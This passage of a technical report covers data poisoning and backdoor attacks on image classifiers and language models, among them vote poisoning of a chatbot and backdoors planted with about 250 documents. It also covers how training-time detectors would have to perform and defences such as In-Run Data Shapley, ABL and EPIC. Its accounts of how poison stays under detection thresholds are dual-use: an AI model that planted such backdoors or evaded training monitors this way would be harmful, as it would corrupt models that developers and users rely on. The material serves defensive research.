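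For the best-known result, researchers trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on clean CIFAR-10 data for 20,000 steps and then ran 1,000 preparatory steps, after which accuracy was 82.09%. One update on a clean trigger batch reduced it to 27.66%. Training used gradient clipping, which scales down any update above a maximum size (here 10).

That result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker changed the updates directly and could see the model's parameters and random seeds. Pang and colleagues also simulated online learning, in which the attacker could only make barely visible changes to the training images, and the drops were far smaller.

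| Setting | Preparation | Accuracy before the last batch | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, altered updates | None, last batch poisoned | 83.38% | 72.07% |
| Federated, altered updates | 1,000 steps, last batch clean | 82.09% | 27.66% |
| Online, altered images | None, last batch poisoned | 83.38% | 80.52% |
| Online, altered images | Yes, last batch poisoned | 81.16% | 70.13% |

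The online rows show the largest image changes tested, which altered each pixel by up to a tenth of its full range. Across the main online experiments, the trigger batch caused drops of about 3 to 12 percentage points. The largest drops also required a higher momentum setting, which controls how far past updates carry over into the next one. Someone who only supplies data would not normally control that setting, and without the higher setting the largest drop was 11 points.

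Most of these experiments altered every image in the preparatory batches. When the attacker could alter only 10% of each batch, the drop was about 2 points, or 6 if the attacker kept refining the trigger batch during preparation. Preparation itself lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 5 points before the trigger batch arrived, and the researchers stopped it early if accuracy fell below a limit such as 80%. A sensitive enough accuracy check might have detected this decline, but it would also react to ordinary fluctuations of the same size.

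In the federated setting, preparation mainly helps the attacker get past clipping. Without clipping, an attacker could reduce accuracy to 10%, chance level for ten classes, with one greatly enlarged update and no preparation. When the maximum update size was lowered from 10 to 1, the prepared attack left accuracy at 69.54%, and with a maximum of 0.1 it left accuracy at 80.98%. Clipping this tight offers real protection but slows normal training.

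Pang and colleagues also compared poisoned images from their accumulative attack with those from an unprepared attack, using four anomaly detectors that score how unusual an image's features are: kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality, Gaussian discriminant analysis and a Gaussian mixture model. The accumulative attack's images scored as less unusual on all four. The paper plots only the scores and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the detectors may still be of some use at a suitable threshold.

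Checking accuracy after every step would detect the attack one step too late. Restoring the checkpoint from just before the trigger batch would not help, because that checkpoint already contains the preparation. The best chance to detect the attack is during the 1,000 preparatory steps. Researchers designed Memorization Discrepancy to find poison during this period by comparing the model with its earlier checkpoints. Workers in distributed training can also spread an attack over many rounds.

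### Reordering clean data

Some attackers need no poisoned examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) assume an attacker who has planted code between the stored data and the model, for example in the file system or the program that draws random batches. This attacker changes no images or labels and controls only which examples the model sees next.

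The order matters because each gradient depends on the steps before it. For N batches with losses L_1 to L_N and starting parameters θ_1, the parameters after one pass are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

The order of the batches doesn't affect the first sum, but it changes the second, which pairs each batch with the ones before it.

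The linear regression model from the start of this report shows the effect. Suppose θ is 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and two batches contain one clean but noisy example each, (1, 3) and (2, 2). If the model trains on (1, 3) first, θ moves to 1.2, and (2, 2) then moves it back to 1.12. In the reverse order, (2, 2) leaves θ at 1 because the model already fits it, and (1, 3) then moves θ to 1.2. An attacker can accumulate such differences over thousands of steps.

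The attacker doesn't need access to the model under attack. Shumailov and colleagues trained a smaller model on the same batches, used it to estimate the loss on each example, and sorted the data by that loss in several ways. The table gives the range of test accuracy across four ways of sorting. AG News is a set of news articles to classify by topic, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

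| Order of the data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches in a new order | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples regrouped into new batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The figures for regrouped images understate the damage because they come from each model's best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still only collecting data. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Changing the order of whole batches had almost no effect on models trained on the news articles.

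An attacker can plant a backdoor with clean data by selecting genuine images whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoned images gave the backdoor an attack success rate of 99%. Selected clean images averaged 91% when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, with wide variation between runs.

A filter that examines one example at a time can't detect these attacks, since every example is genuine. Training accuracy may not help either. On CIFAR-10, models trained on reordered batches reached over 99% accuracy on their training data, compared with 95.5% in normal training, even though test accuracy fell by 11 or 12 points. Regrouping examples into different batches should be easier to notice, because batches sorted by loss have unusually high or low average losses. When only the order of whole batches changes, each batch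 looks normal and only the sequence is unusual. An operator could compare that sequence with the intended random order, unless the attacker also controls the record of it. Shumailov and colleagues observe that developers rarely check whether their sampling is random.

### Votes from a single user

Chatbot users have much less control over training. They cannot supply model answers or decide when the model is updated, but many developers let them vote answers up or down and later train on the votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what one user could achieve this way. The user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever the model picks it. Because the model wrote the answer, the false statement enters the training data as an ordinary response with an ordinary vote.

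The researchers simulated this by training Zephyr-7B, an openly available language model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. One false statement concerned an invented animal called a wag. The model chose this statement in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?" For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

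With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones from other users' votes, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do not cancel them. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a monitor that tracked only such scores would have missed the change.

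The effect on open-ended answers was much weaker. At the standard amount of poison, the model did not repeat the false claims about the wag or the news when asked an open question. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was the exception, with 60% of the model's solutions switching off a standard security check on web connections after training on 200 poisoned examples. This may be because the model could already write the code both ways, so training only had to make the insecure version more likely.

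Most of these results used KTO, a training method that learns from separate up and down votes. With DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. Judging by these numbers, the choice of method seems to matter a good deal, although they describe the two as comparable. They worked with fixed sets of votes on small models, so they did not test whether a commercial service would filter out a user who repeatedly sends such prompts.

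## What detection during training has to achieve

A detector that monitors training has to raise an alarm before an attack succeeds, without raising so many false alarms that the operator stops responding. Manufacturers faced the same trade-off in the 1920s, when they began to monitor production for faults. Statisticians now call this problem quickest change detection, and their definitions can be used to specify how well a poisoning detector would need to perform.

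### Measuring delay and false alarms

In the basic problem that Halme and Koivunen (2026) set out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a series of measurements follows one probability distribution up to an unknown step and a different one afterwards. The detector must decide whether to stop at step n using only the first n measurements. This rules out methods such as Telltale, but a detector can still use stored past data and earlier checkpoints.

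Detection delay is the number of training steps between the first poisoned update and the alarm. The false-alarm interval is the average number of clean steps between false alarms, which statisticians call the average run length. A longer interval means a longer delay, and for a long interval γ no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

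Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the distribution after the change differs from the one before. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in language-model output, explains the formula by treating I as the average evidence from each measurement after the change and ln γ as the total evidence the detector needs before it can stop.

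Suppose poison raises some training signal by half its normal standard deviation. If the signal is normally distributed, I is 0.5²/2, or 0.125. With an average of one false alarm per 130,000 steps, the minimum delay is about 94 steps, and a run of 130,000 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average of about 2.5 million steps between false alarms, but this raises the minimum delay only to about 118 steps. When poison has a steady, visible effect, an operator can therefore make false alarms rare with little added delay.

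Training runs usually have a fixed length, and Huang and Veeravalli (2025) use measures that suit them better in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*. They limit the probability of any false alarm during the run, and they replace average delay with latency, a delay that the detector exceeds only with a small chosen probability. If the detector has to learn what is normal from the run itself, their guarantee requires a clean period at the start. For the half-deviation shift, 130,000 steps and a 5% chance of a false alarm, their formula gives about 5,200 clean steps. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theory also assumes that clean measurements keep the same distribution, which is least realistic early in training.

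An operator who also wants to remove poisoned examples needs to know what share of them the detector catches and what share of clean examples it wrongly flags. The detector must also use little enough computation and memory to run alongside training.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

How soon detection must happen depends on how quickly poison takes effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

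Each poisoned document consisted of a short passage of ordinary text, a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. Training on these documents taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, and the final increase exceeded 200, but it failed with 100 documents. Larger models trained on far more clean text, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

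Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with two British institutes, published charts showing how the backdoor developed. In the two largest models, the trigger produced no gibberish until the models had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The effect then grew quickly and levelled off after 200 to 300. In the smallest model, the rise came later, after roughly 150 to 250 documents.

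In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and set the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch to 10%, 25% or 50%. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. When the share was higher, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total to succeed, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data. At a given share, it made little difference whether a poisoned batch came at every step or every fifth step.

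The fastest attack used batches that contained only poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues started from Pythia checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run, and each time the attack success rate was high after four batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples.

### How late an alarm can be

The deadline for detection is better expressed as an amount of poison than as a number of steps, because the attacker decides how far apart the poisoned examples are. For scattered poisoned documents, this means raising the alarm before the model has trained on about 100 of them. If 250 documents are spread over 130,000 steps, one arrives every 520 steps on average, and the hundredth arrives around step 52,000. With 500 documents, the hundredth arrives around step 26,000. With fully poisoned batches, the operator has about three steps.

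That figure comes from a simple backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Their largest model is also small by current standards. Anthropic notes that more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant. However, the agent backdoor by Hu and colleagues had some success with 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used.

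Detecting poisoning late still has some value, because clean training afterward can weaken a backdoor. When the researchers trained Pythia on clean data after five fully poisoned batches, the backdoor weakened, but more and more slowly. Simulated safety training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English, reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. But Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived several stages of clean training, so an operator cannot count on later training to remove a backdoor.

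Some evidence of a backdoor also fades as training continues. Just after the poisoned batches, strings that only resembled the trigger sometimes made the Pythia model switch language too. A tester might have noticed this without knowing the exact trigger. After further clean training, the model responded to such strings almost normally again, while the real trigger still worked. In this experiment, the best time to test for the backdoor was therefore soon after the poisoned batches.

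### One document in a million

When poison is scattered through the training data, the operator has plenty of time to detect it but very little evidence. The largest training set in the study has 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens and batches contain 2 million, the set holds 260 million documents, and the run takes 130,000 steps of about 2,000 documents each. A batch of 2 million tokens is realistic, since Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model on 210 billion tokens in 100,000 steps, or 2.1 million tokens per step.

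Suppose a detector examines each document and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It will flag 260,000 clean documents over the run, or two per step. Even if it also flags all 250 poisoned documents, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents will be poisoned. Reviewing every flagged document for a minute would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Discarding all the flagged documents without reading them would remove only 0.1% of the training data, so a detector with this error rate could be a useful filter even though it is too inaccurate to use as an alarm. To leave fewer than 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, the filter would have to catch more than 60% of them. An attacker who expected the filter could plant more documents. If the attacker planted 2,500 and the filter caught 90% of them, about 250 would remain in the training data.

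The operator could count flags across all documents, rather than rely on any one, and stop the run when the total is higher than chance would explain. The table shows how well this would work by step 52,000, when the model has trained on 104 million documents. It assumes that the detector flags all 100 poisoned documents, that false flags are independent, and that the operator knows the normal rate of false flags exactly.

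| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Expected false flags by step 52,000 | Typical random variation | Excess from 100 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 104,000 | 322 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,040 | 32 | 3.1 standard deviations |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 104 | 10 | 9.8 standard deviations |

Under these favourable assumptions, the detector can wrongly flag at most about one clean document in 100,000. If it caught only half the poison, the excess in the middle row would fall to about 1.6 standard deviations, too little to raise an alarm. In practice the false-positive rate would have to be even lower. Souly and colleagues point out that real data contain many anomalies, so methods that look for unusual text tend to produce false positives.

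### Why the batch average hides the poison

A monitor that records only one average per batch avoids these individual flags, but it also loses nearly all the evidence. Suppose that each document has a score, such as its loss, and that scores of clean documents have standard deviation σ. A batch of B documents includes m poisoned ones, each k standard deviations above the clean mean. The poison raises the batch average by mkσ/B. The average also varies by chance, with standard deviation σ/√B, so the shift relative to this normal variation is

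$$z = \frac{mk\sigma / B}{\sigma/\sqrt{B}} = \frac{mk}{\sqrt{B}}$$

A document 10 standard deviations above the mean would stand out on its own. In a batch of 2,000, it shifts the batch average by only 10/√2,000, or 0.22, of that average's standard deviation, and one step in 520 contains such a document. Averaging over more steps does not help, because it adds clean documents along with the poisoned ones. Over the whole run, 250 such documents shift the average by 0.16 of its standard deviation, even if nothing else changes during training.

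Change-detection theory leads to the same conclusion. A detector with one false alarm per 130,000 steps needs nearly 12 units of evidence. If it has only batch averages and no information about which batches are poisoned, the whole run supplies about 0.01 units.

With so little evidence, the logarithmic formula for delay no longer applies. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses an adversary who knows the false-alarm interval and keeps the poisoned distribution so close to the normal one that delay grows in proportion to the interval, even for the best possible detector, so making false alarms ten times rarer makes the delay ten times longer. In the paper's model, the adversary usually has to do less damage at each step to stay this well hidden. Someone who scatters 250 poisoned documents through a huge corpus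 stays similarly hidden without any effort, because the large amount of clean text hardly weakens the backdoor.

A detector for pretraining therefore needs a measurement for each document, or at least each small group. Storing one four-byte number for each of the 260 million documents would take about a gigabyte. Storing every per-example gradient from one batch of a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 52 terabytes at two bytes per entry, so a practical detector has to reduce each gradient to a few numbers as training proceeds.

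### Why the model's overall quality gives little warning

Developers already track how well a model predicts clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how poison affects this. They trained language models at several poison rates and compared each with a clean model of the same design, trained on the same number of tokens. Perplexity on clean text rose with the poison rate ε approximately as

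$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Halder and colleagues prove that if the training loss varies smoothly and the clean model has reached its optimum, the exponent a should generally be 2. A tenth of the poison would then do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training progress. The experiments also used more poison than backdoor studies do, so extending the curve down to 0.00016% would be a guess. Any rise at that rate is likely to be very small, and an operator would have no matching clean model to compare against.

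Two other results support this. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, including two planted backdoors, and altered 1.8% of the training data, about 11,000 times the share of poison in Souly and colleagues' largest run. Training still proceeded almost as it did for the unaltered model. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoored Pythia model on eight standard benchmarks, and it scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each.

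### A small learner under concentrated attack

The same requirements are much easier to meet when poison makes up a large share of each batch. Suppose a spam filter updates every hour on 100 messages, 10 of them poisoned, and the poisoned messages score three standard deviations above the clean mean. The batch average then shifts by 10 × 3/√100 = 3 of its own standard deviations at every update. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 updates (more than a year), the formula gives a minimum delay of about two updates.

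A flag is also more likely to be correct here. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean messages would make one such mistake every 11 updates. Even if it caught only half the poison, about 98% of the messages it flagged would be poisoned.

Fine-tuning falls between these cases. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant the language-switching backdoor with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector would wrongly flag about one example in the smallest dataset and 100 in the largest. The batch size was one, so poisoned examples were never averaged with clean ones. But a higher learning rate would leave a detector less time to act. With 1,000 examples, raising the rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

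An attacker can give up some speed to become harder to detect. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tests this on a world model, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change. The defender screened new data with a cumulative test, which adds up evidence from successive prediction errors. The test detected aggressive poison but was much less effective when the attacker limited how far the poisoned data departed from normal.

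Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage is smaller during training, especially against an attacker who supplies a live stream of data and can adapt the poison.

The table applies these requirements to five training settings. The figures for pretraining and the small learner use the assumptions in the examples above.

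| Training setting | Latest useful alarm | Tolerable false alarms | Share of poison to catch | Computation and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 250 scattered documents | Before about 100 poisoned documents, or 52,000 steps | At most 1 clean document in 100,000 flagged | Nearly all for an alarm, over 60% for a filter | A few numbers per document |
| Pretraining, fully poisoned batches | Within about 3 steps | Less than one false alarm per run | Enough to recognise one bad batch | A few numbers per batch may be enough |
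| Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Before 50 to 90 poisoned examples, or 20 at a high learning rate | About 1 clean example in 1,000 flagged, fewer for large datasets | Enough to leave less than the number the attack needs | A separate check of every example is affordable |
| Small continual learner, 10% poison | Within a few updates | One per 10,000 updates | About half is enough for an alarm | Low, with batch averages often sufficient |
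| Accumulative poisoning | Before the trigger batch, after up to 1,000 preparatory steps | Less than one per several thousand steps | Enough to reveal the preparation | A record that covers many past steps |

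## Measuring each example's effect as it is trained on

Averaging over a batch hides scattered poison, so a pretraining monitor needs at least one measurement per document. Ordinary training already produces most of what this requires.

### Four signals from one example

The loss on the example is the signal that takes the least compute. The size and direction of the example's gradient are two more signals. An operator with a trusted example can also calculate the dot product of the new example's gradient and the trusted one's, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. As in accumulative poisoning, a negative product means that a small step on the new example raises the loss on the trusted one.

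Suppose we again have the one-parameter model y = θx, with θ = 1, a true relation of y = 2x, and a batch of three clean examples and one poisoned one. The operator has also checked a separate example, (1, 2), whose gradient is −1.

| Example in the batch | Loss | Gradient | Dot product with the trusted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| (3, 6) | 4.5 | −9 | 9 |
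| (2, −5), poisoned | 24.5 | +14 | −14 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the three clean examples would lower the trusted loss by about 0.025, 0.1 and 0.225. The poisoned one would raise it by about 0.35, so the four effects cancel, as the gradients do.

All four signals reveal the poison here, but real attacks are less obvious. Clean-label poison can have an ordinary loss and gradient size. Backdoors are especially hard to detect with the dot product. A good backdoor leaves the model's behaviour on clean inputs unchanged, so the gradient of a backdoor example may have a dot product near zero with every clean trusted example. A trusted example containing the trigger would be more useful, but the operator does not know the trigger.

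### Multiplying gradients without storing them

For a batch of B examples and a model with P parameters, the per-example gradients contain B × P numbers, which is why a single batch could fill 52 terabytes in the earlier example. Calculating the gradients one at a time saves memory but makes training at least B times slower. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid both problems in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* with a method they adapted from research on privacy and call the ghost dot-product.

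The method relies on how a network calculates gradients. A linear layer takes a list of input activations a, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and produces a list of outputs s = aW. Back-propagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, then works backwards from the loss and finds an error b_k for each output, which is the rate at which the loss changes with s_k. The weight W_jk connects input j to output k. Raising it by a small amount raises s_k by a_j times that amount, so its entry in the gradient is a_j b_k. The dot product of the gradients from examples 1 and 2 is then

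$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} a^{(1)}_j b^{(1)}_k \, a^{(2)}_j b^{(2)}_k = \Big(\sum_j a^{(1)}_j a^{(2)}_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k b^{(1)}_k b^{(2)}_k\Big)$$

The right-hand side uses only activations and errors, which back-propagation has already produced for every example in the batch.

Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs. Example 1 has activations (1, 2, 0) and errors (0.5, −1), and example 2 has activations (2, 1, 1) and errors (2, −1). The dot product of the activations is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and the dot product of the errors is 1 + 1 = 2, so the dot product of the gradients is 4 × 2 = 8. Computing the gradients in full gives the same answer. Their six entries are 0.5, −1, 1, −2, 0 and 0 for example 1, and 4, −2, 2, −1, 2 and −1 for example 2, so their dot product is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 8.

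The saving is greater for larger layers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million gradient entries per example, but only 8,192 activations and errors. The program repeats the calculation for each layer and adds up the results. If it puts the trusted example into the same batch, one backward pass gives the dot product of that example's gradient with every training example's gradient.

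Text takes more work because each token has its own activations and errors. The program combines every token of one document with every token of the other, which requires two tables of T² numbers for documents of T tokens. This saves memory only if 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. For the layer above, the limit is about 2,900 tokens, and computing that layer's gradients directly takes less memory for longer documents.

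### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues used this method to estimate how much each training example contributes to a model. They started from the Shapley value, a game theory concept that averages what an example adds to every possible subset of the other examples. Calculating it usually means retraining the model on many subsets. Their technique, In-Run Data Shapley, instead calculates each example's value at each training step and adds these values up over the run.

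When the learning rate η is small, the effects of the examples in a batch on the trusted loss simply add together. The value of example z at one step, counted as a reduction in that loss, is then

$$\phi_z \approx \eta \; g_{\text{trusted}} \cdot g_z$$

where g is the gradient from each example. This is the first-order version. The second-order version also subtracts

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\; g_z^{\mathsf T} H \sum_{j} g_j$$

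where the sum covers the whole batch and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the trusted loss. This term lowers the value of an example when the batch contains others like it. Scattered poisoned documents rarely share a batch, so the extra term would probably do little to reveal them.

Wang and colleagues timed both versions on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using one graphics processor. Training with the first-order version took almost the same time as normal training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than calculating each gradient separately. The first-order estimate of how much a step changed the trusted loss was generally within 10% of the true figure, and the second-order estimate was within 4%.

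The researchers then valued the texts in a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, a public training corpus, and removed every text with a negative value. A model trained on the rest needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This is good evidence that the values are meaningful, but a negative value would be a poor sign of poison, because about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values even though the corpus had already been cleaned several times. The values also changed during training, so an operator could not use one fixed threshold for the whole run. When the trusted example was a mathematical text, general web pages were helpful for the first few steps, then slightly harmful, and eventually had almost no effect.

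The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, which it uses to rescale each parameter's update. An example's effect therefore depends on earlier batches as well as its own gradient. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rescaling with a linear approximation so that the ghost method would still work.

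| Training GPT-2 small, 16 texts per batch | Texts per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Adam without measurement | 92.41 | 5,179 MB |
| Adam with the ghost method | 87.85 | 5,180 MB |
| Adam with separate gradients | 25.58 | 12,965 MB |

The ghost method ran at 95.1% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory. Separate gradients took about 7.8 gigabytes of extra memory, roughly the size of 16 copies of 124 million four-byte numbers.

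It is less clear how much accuracy an operator would lose by using the simpler formula with Adam. Ding and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between their exact Adam formula and the measured effect of each example, and 0.98 between the exact formula and their faster approximation. For the simpler formula, they report 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different parts of the paper. The two papers also report different results on a basic test, in which the trusted text was partly a copy of a training text. Using the simpler formula, Wang and colleagues ranked the original text first out of about 320,000. Ding and colleagues ranked it 166th on average out of about 1,000 with that formula, compared with third with their own. Ding and colleagues used a smaller model and much less data, which might explain some of the difference.

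Both papers show that measuring every example need not slow training much, at least for a model of this size. But they are about valuing ordinary data, so their results do not show how poisoned documents would score.

### Shortening gradients at random

The ghost method compares only examples in the same backward pass. To compare a document with one from 10,000 steps earlier, the program has to keep a record of the earlier gradient. Random projection makes that record small enough to store. The program multiplies each gradient entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random, and adds up the results. It repeats this with k different sets of signs, using the same sets for every example, and keeps only the k sums. To estimate the dot product of two examples' gradients, it multiplies their matching sums and averages the k products.

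For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 5. With two plus signs, the sums are 3 and 4, and their product is 12. With a plus and a minus, the sums are 1 and −2, and their product is −2. Neither estimate is close, but their average is exactly 5. The other two sets of signs flip the sign of both sums, so they give the same products.

The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of sums, and hardly depends on the number of parameters. With 1,000 sums, the estimated cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the two gradients' lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1) is typically off by 0.03 to 0.05. Those sums take up 4 kilobytes, whereas the full gradient of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Records for 260 million documents would fill about a terabyte, which a developer training a model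 that large can easily afford to store.

The program doesn't have to calculate the full gradient first. In a linear layer, it can shorten the lists of activations and errors separately and then multiply the shortened lists, which loses some accuracy. TRAK, an earlier method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, also uses random projection, but Wang and colleagues consider it hard to scale up because it usually combines results from several trained models.

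A monitor could compare stored records to help find poisoned documents that arrive thousands of steps apart but push the model in the same direction. However, a document's gradient changes as the model learns, so comparisons become less reliable as the number of steps between documents grows. Projecting the gradients also introduces error, and the monitor cannot detect similarities smaller than that error.

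### Examples the model learns too quickly

The method in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (ABL) uses only each example's loss. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time. Under every attack, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

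Simply removing the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs does not work. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore widens the gap by replacing the loss ℓ on each image during early training with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

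Training lowers an image's loss as usual while it is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the sign of the gradient is reversed, so training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays near 0.5, but the loss on most poisoned images falls so fast that it drops past this limit.

After this stage, which lasted 20 epochs in the main experiments, the program isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. It then trains on the full dataset to recover accuracy, and in the final epochs raises the loss on the isolated images to break the link between trigger and label. Li and colleagues tested ten attacks and reported success rates close to chance, with almost the same accuracy as training on clean data. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 3.04% and accuracy was 86.11%. The isolated 1% was enough even when half of the data was poisoned.

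ABL is more a repair method than a detection method. It isolates 1% of the data whether or not any of it is poisoned, and by then the model has already learned any backdoor. Its assumption that poisoned examples have lower loss can also fail. Gao and colleagues found that poison from the Narcissus attack always had a higher loss than clean data.

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) tried to make the isolation more accurate in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*. They note that average loss differs between classes, so images from an easy class can be mistaken for poison when all images are ranked together by loss. Their method, PIPD, treats the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probable poison and the 20% with the highest as probably clean. It finds the internal features that differ most between these groups and uses them to divide the whole dataset. It then adds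 the images that look clean to the clean group and repeats the process eight times. On CIFAR-10, PIPD found 99.95% of the poison on average and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean images. But the first ranking came after 200 epochs, and this delay makes the method even less useful as an early warning.

### Examples with isolated gradients

EPIC looks for poison that makes a model misclassify one chosen image. The attacker changes training images slightly so that their gradients resemble the gradient the chosen image would produce with the wrong label. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that out of 500 poisoned images, about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when a network was trained from scratch, and about 90% when only its last layer was trained.

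Removing high-loss images discarded many clean ones and missed most of the poison, because these effective images did not have the highest loss. As training continued, however, their gradients moved away from those of their own class and towards that of the chosen image. Each image started from a different picture and its gradient followed a different path, so the gradients also ended up isolated from one another.

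The network first trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs as a warm-up. EPIC then selects representative images from each class, between 10% and 30% of the data, so that every image has a gradient close to that of some representative. It assigns each image to its nearest representative and discards any representative with no other image assigned to it. EPIC repeats this every few epochs. To save time, it measures distances with the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input, which captures most of the variation in gradient size and takes little more computation than the loss itself.

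The table shows the results for the main attacks. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope target one chosen image, and Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the training images. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of a large image dataset.

| Attack | Training | Attack success, without and with EPIC | Accuracy, without and with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
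| Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10, from scratch | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10, last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
| Bullseye Polytope | TinyImageNet, from scratch | 40% → 0% | 61.80% → 57.50% |

A full run on CIFAR-10 took 78 minutes without the defence and between 88 and 110 minutes with it. When training from scratch, the defence lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, a large drop for a developer who has no evidence of an attack. Selecting fewer representatives reduced the drop against Gradient Matching to about 2.5 points, with an attack success rate of 2.3%.

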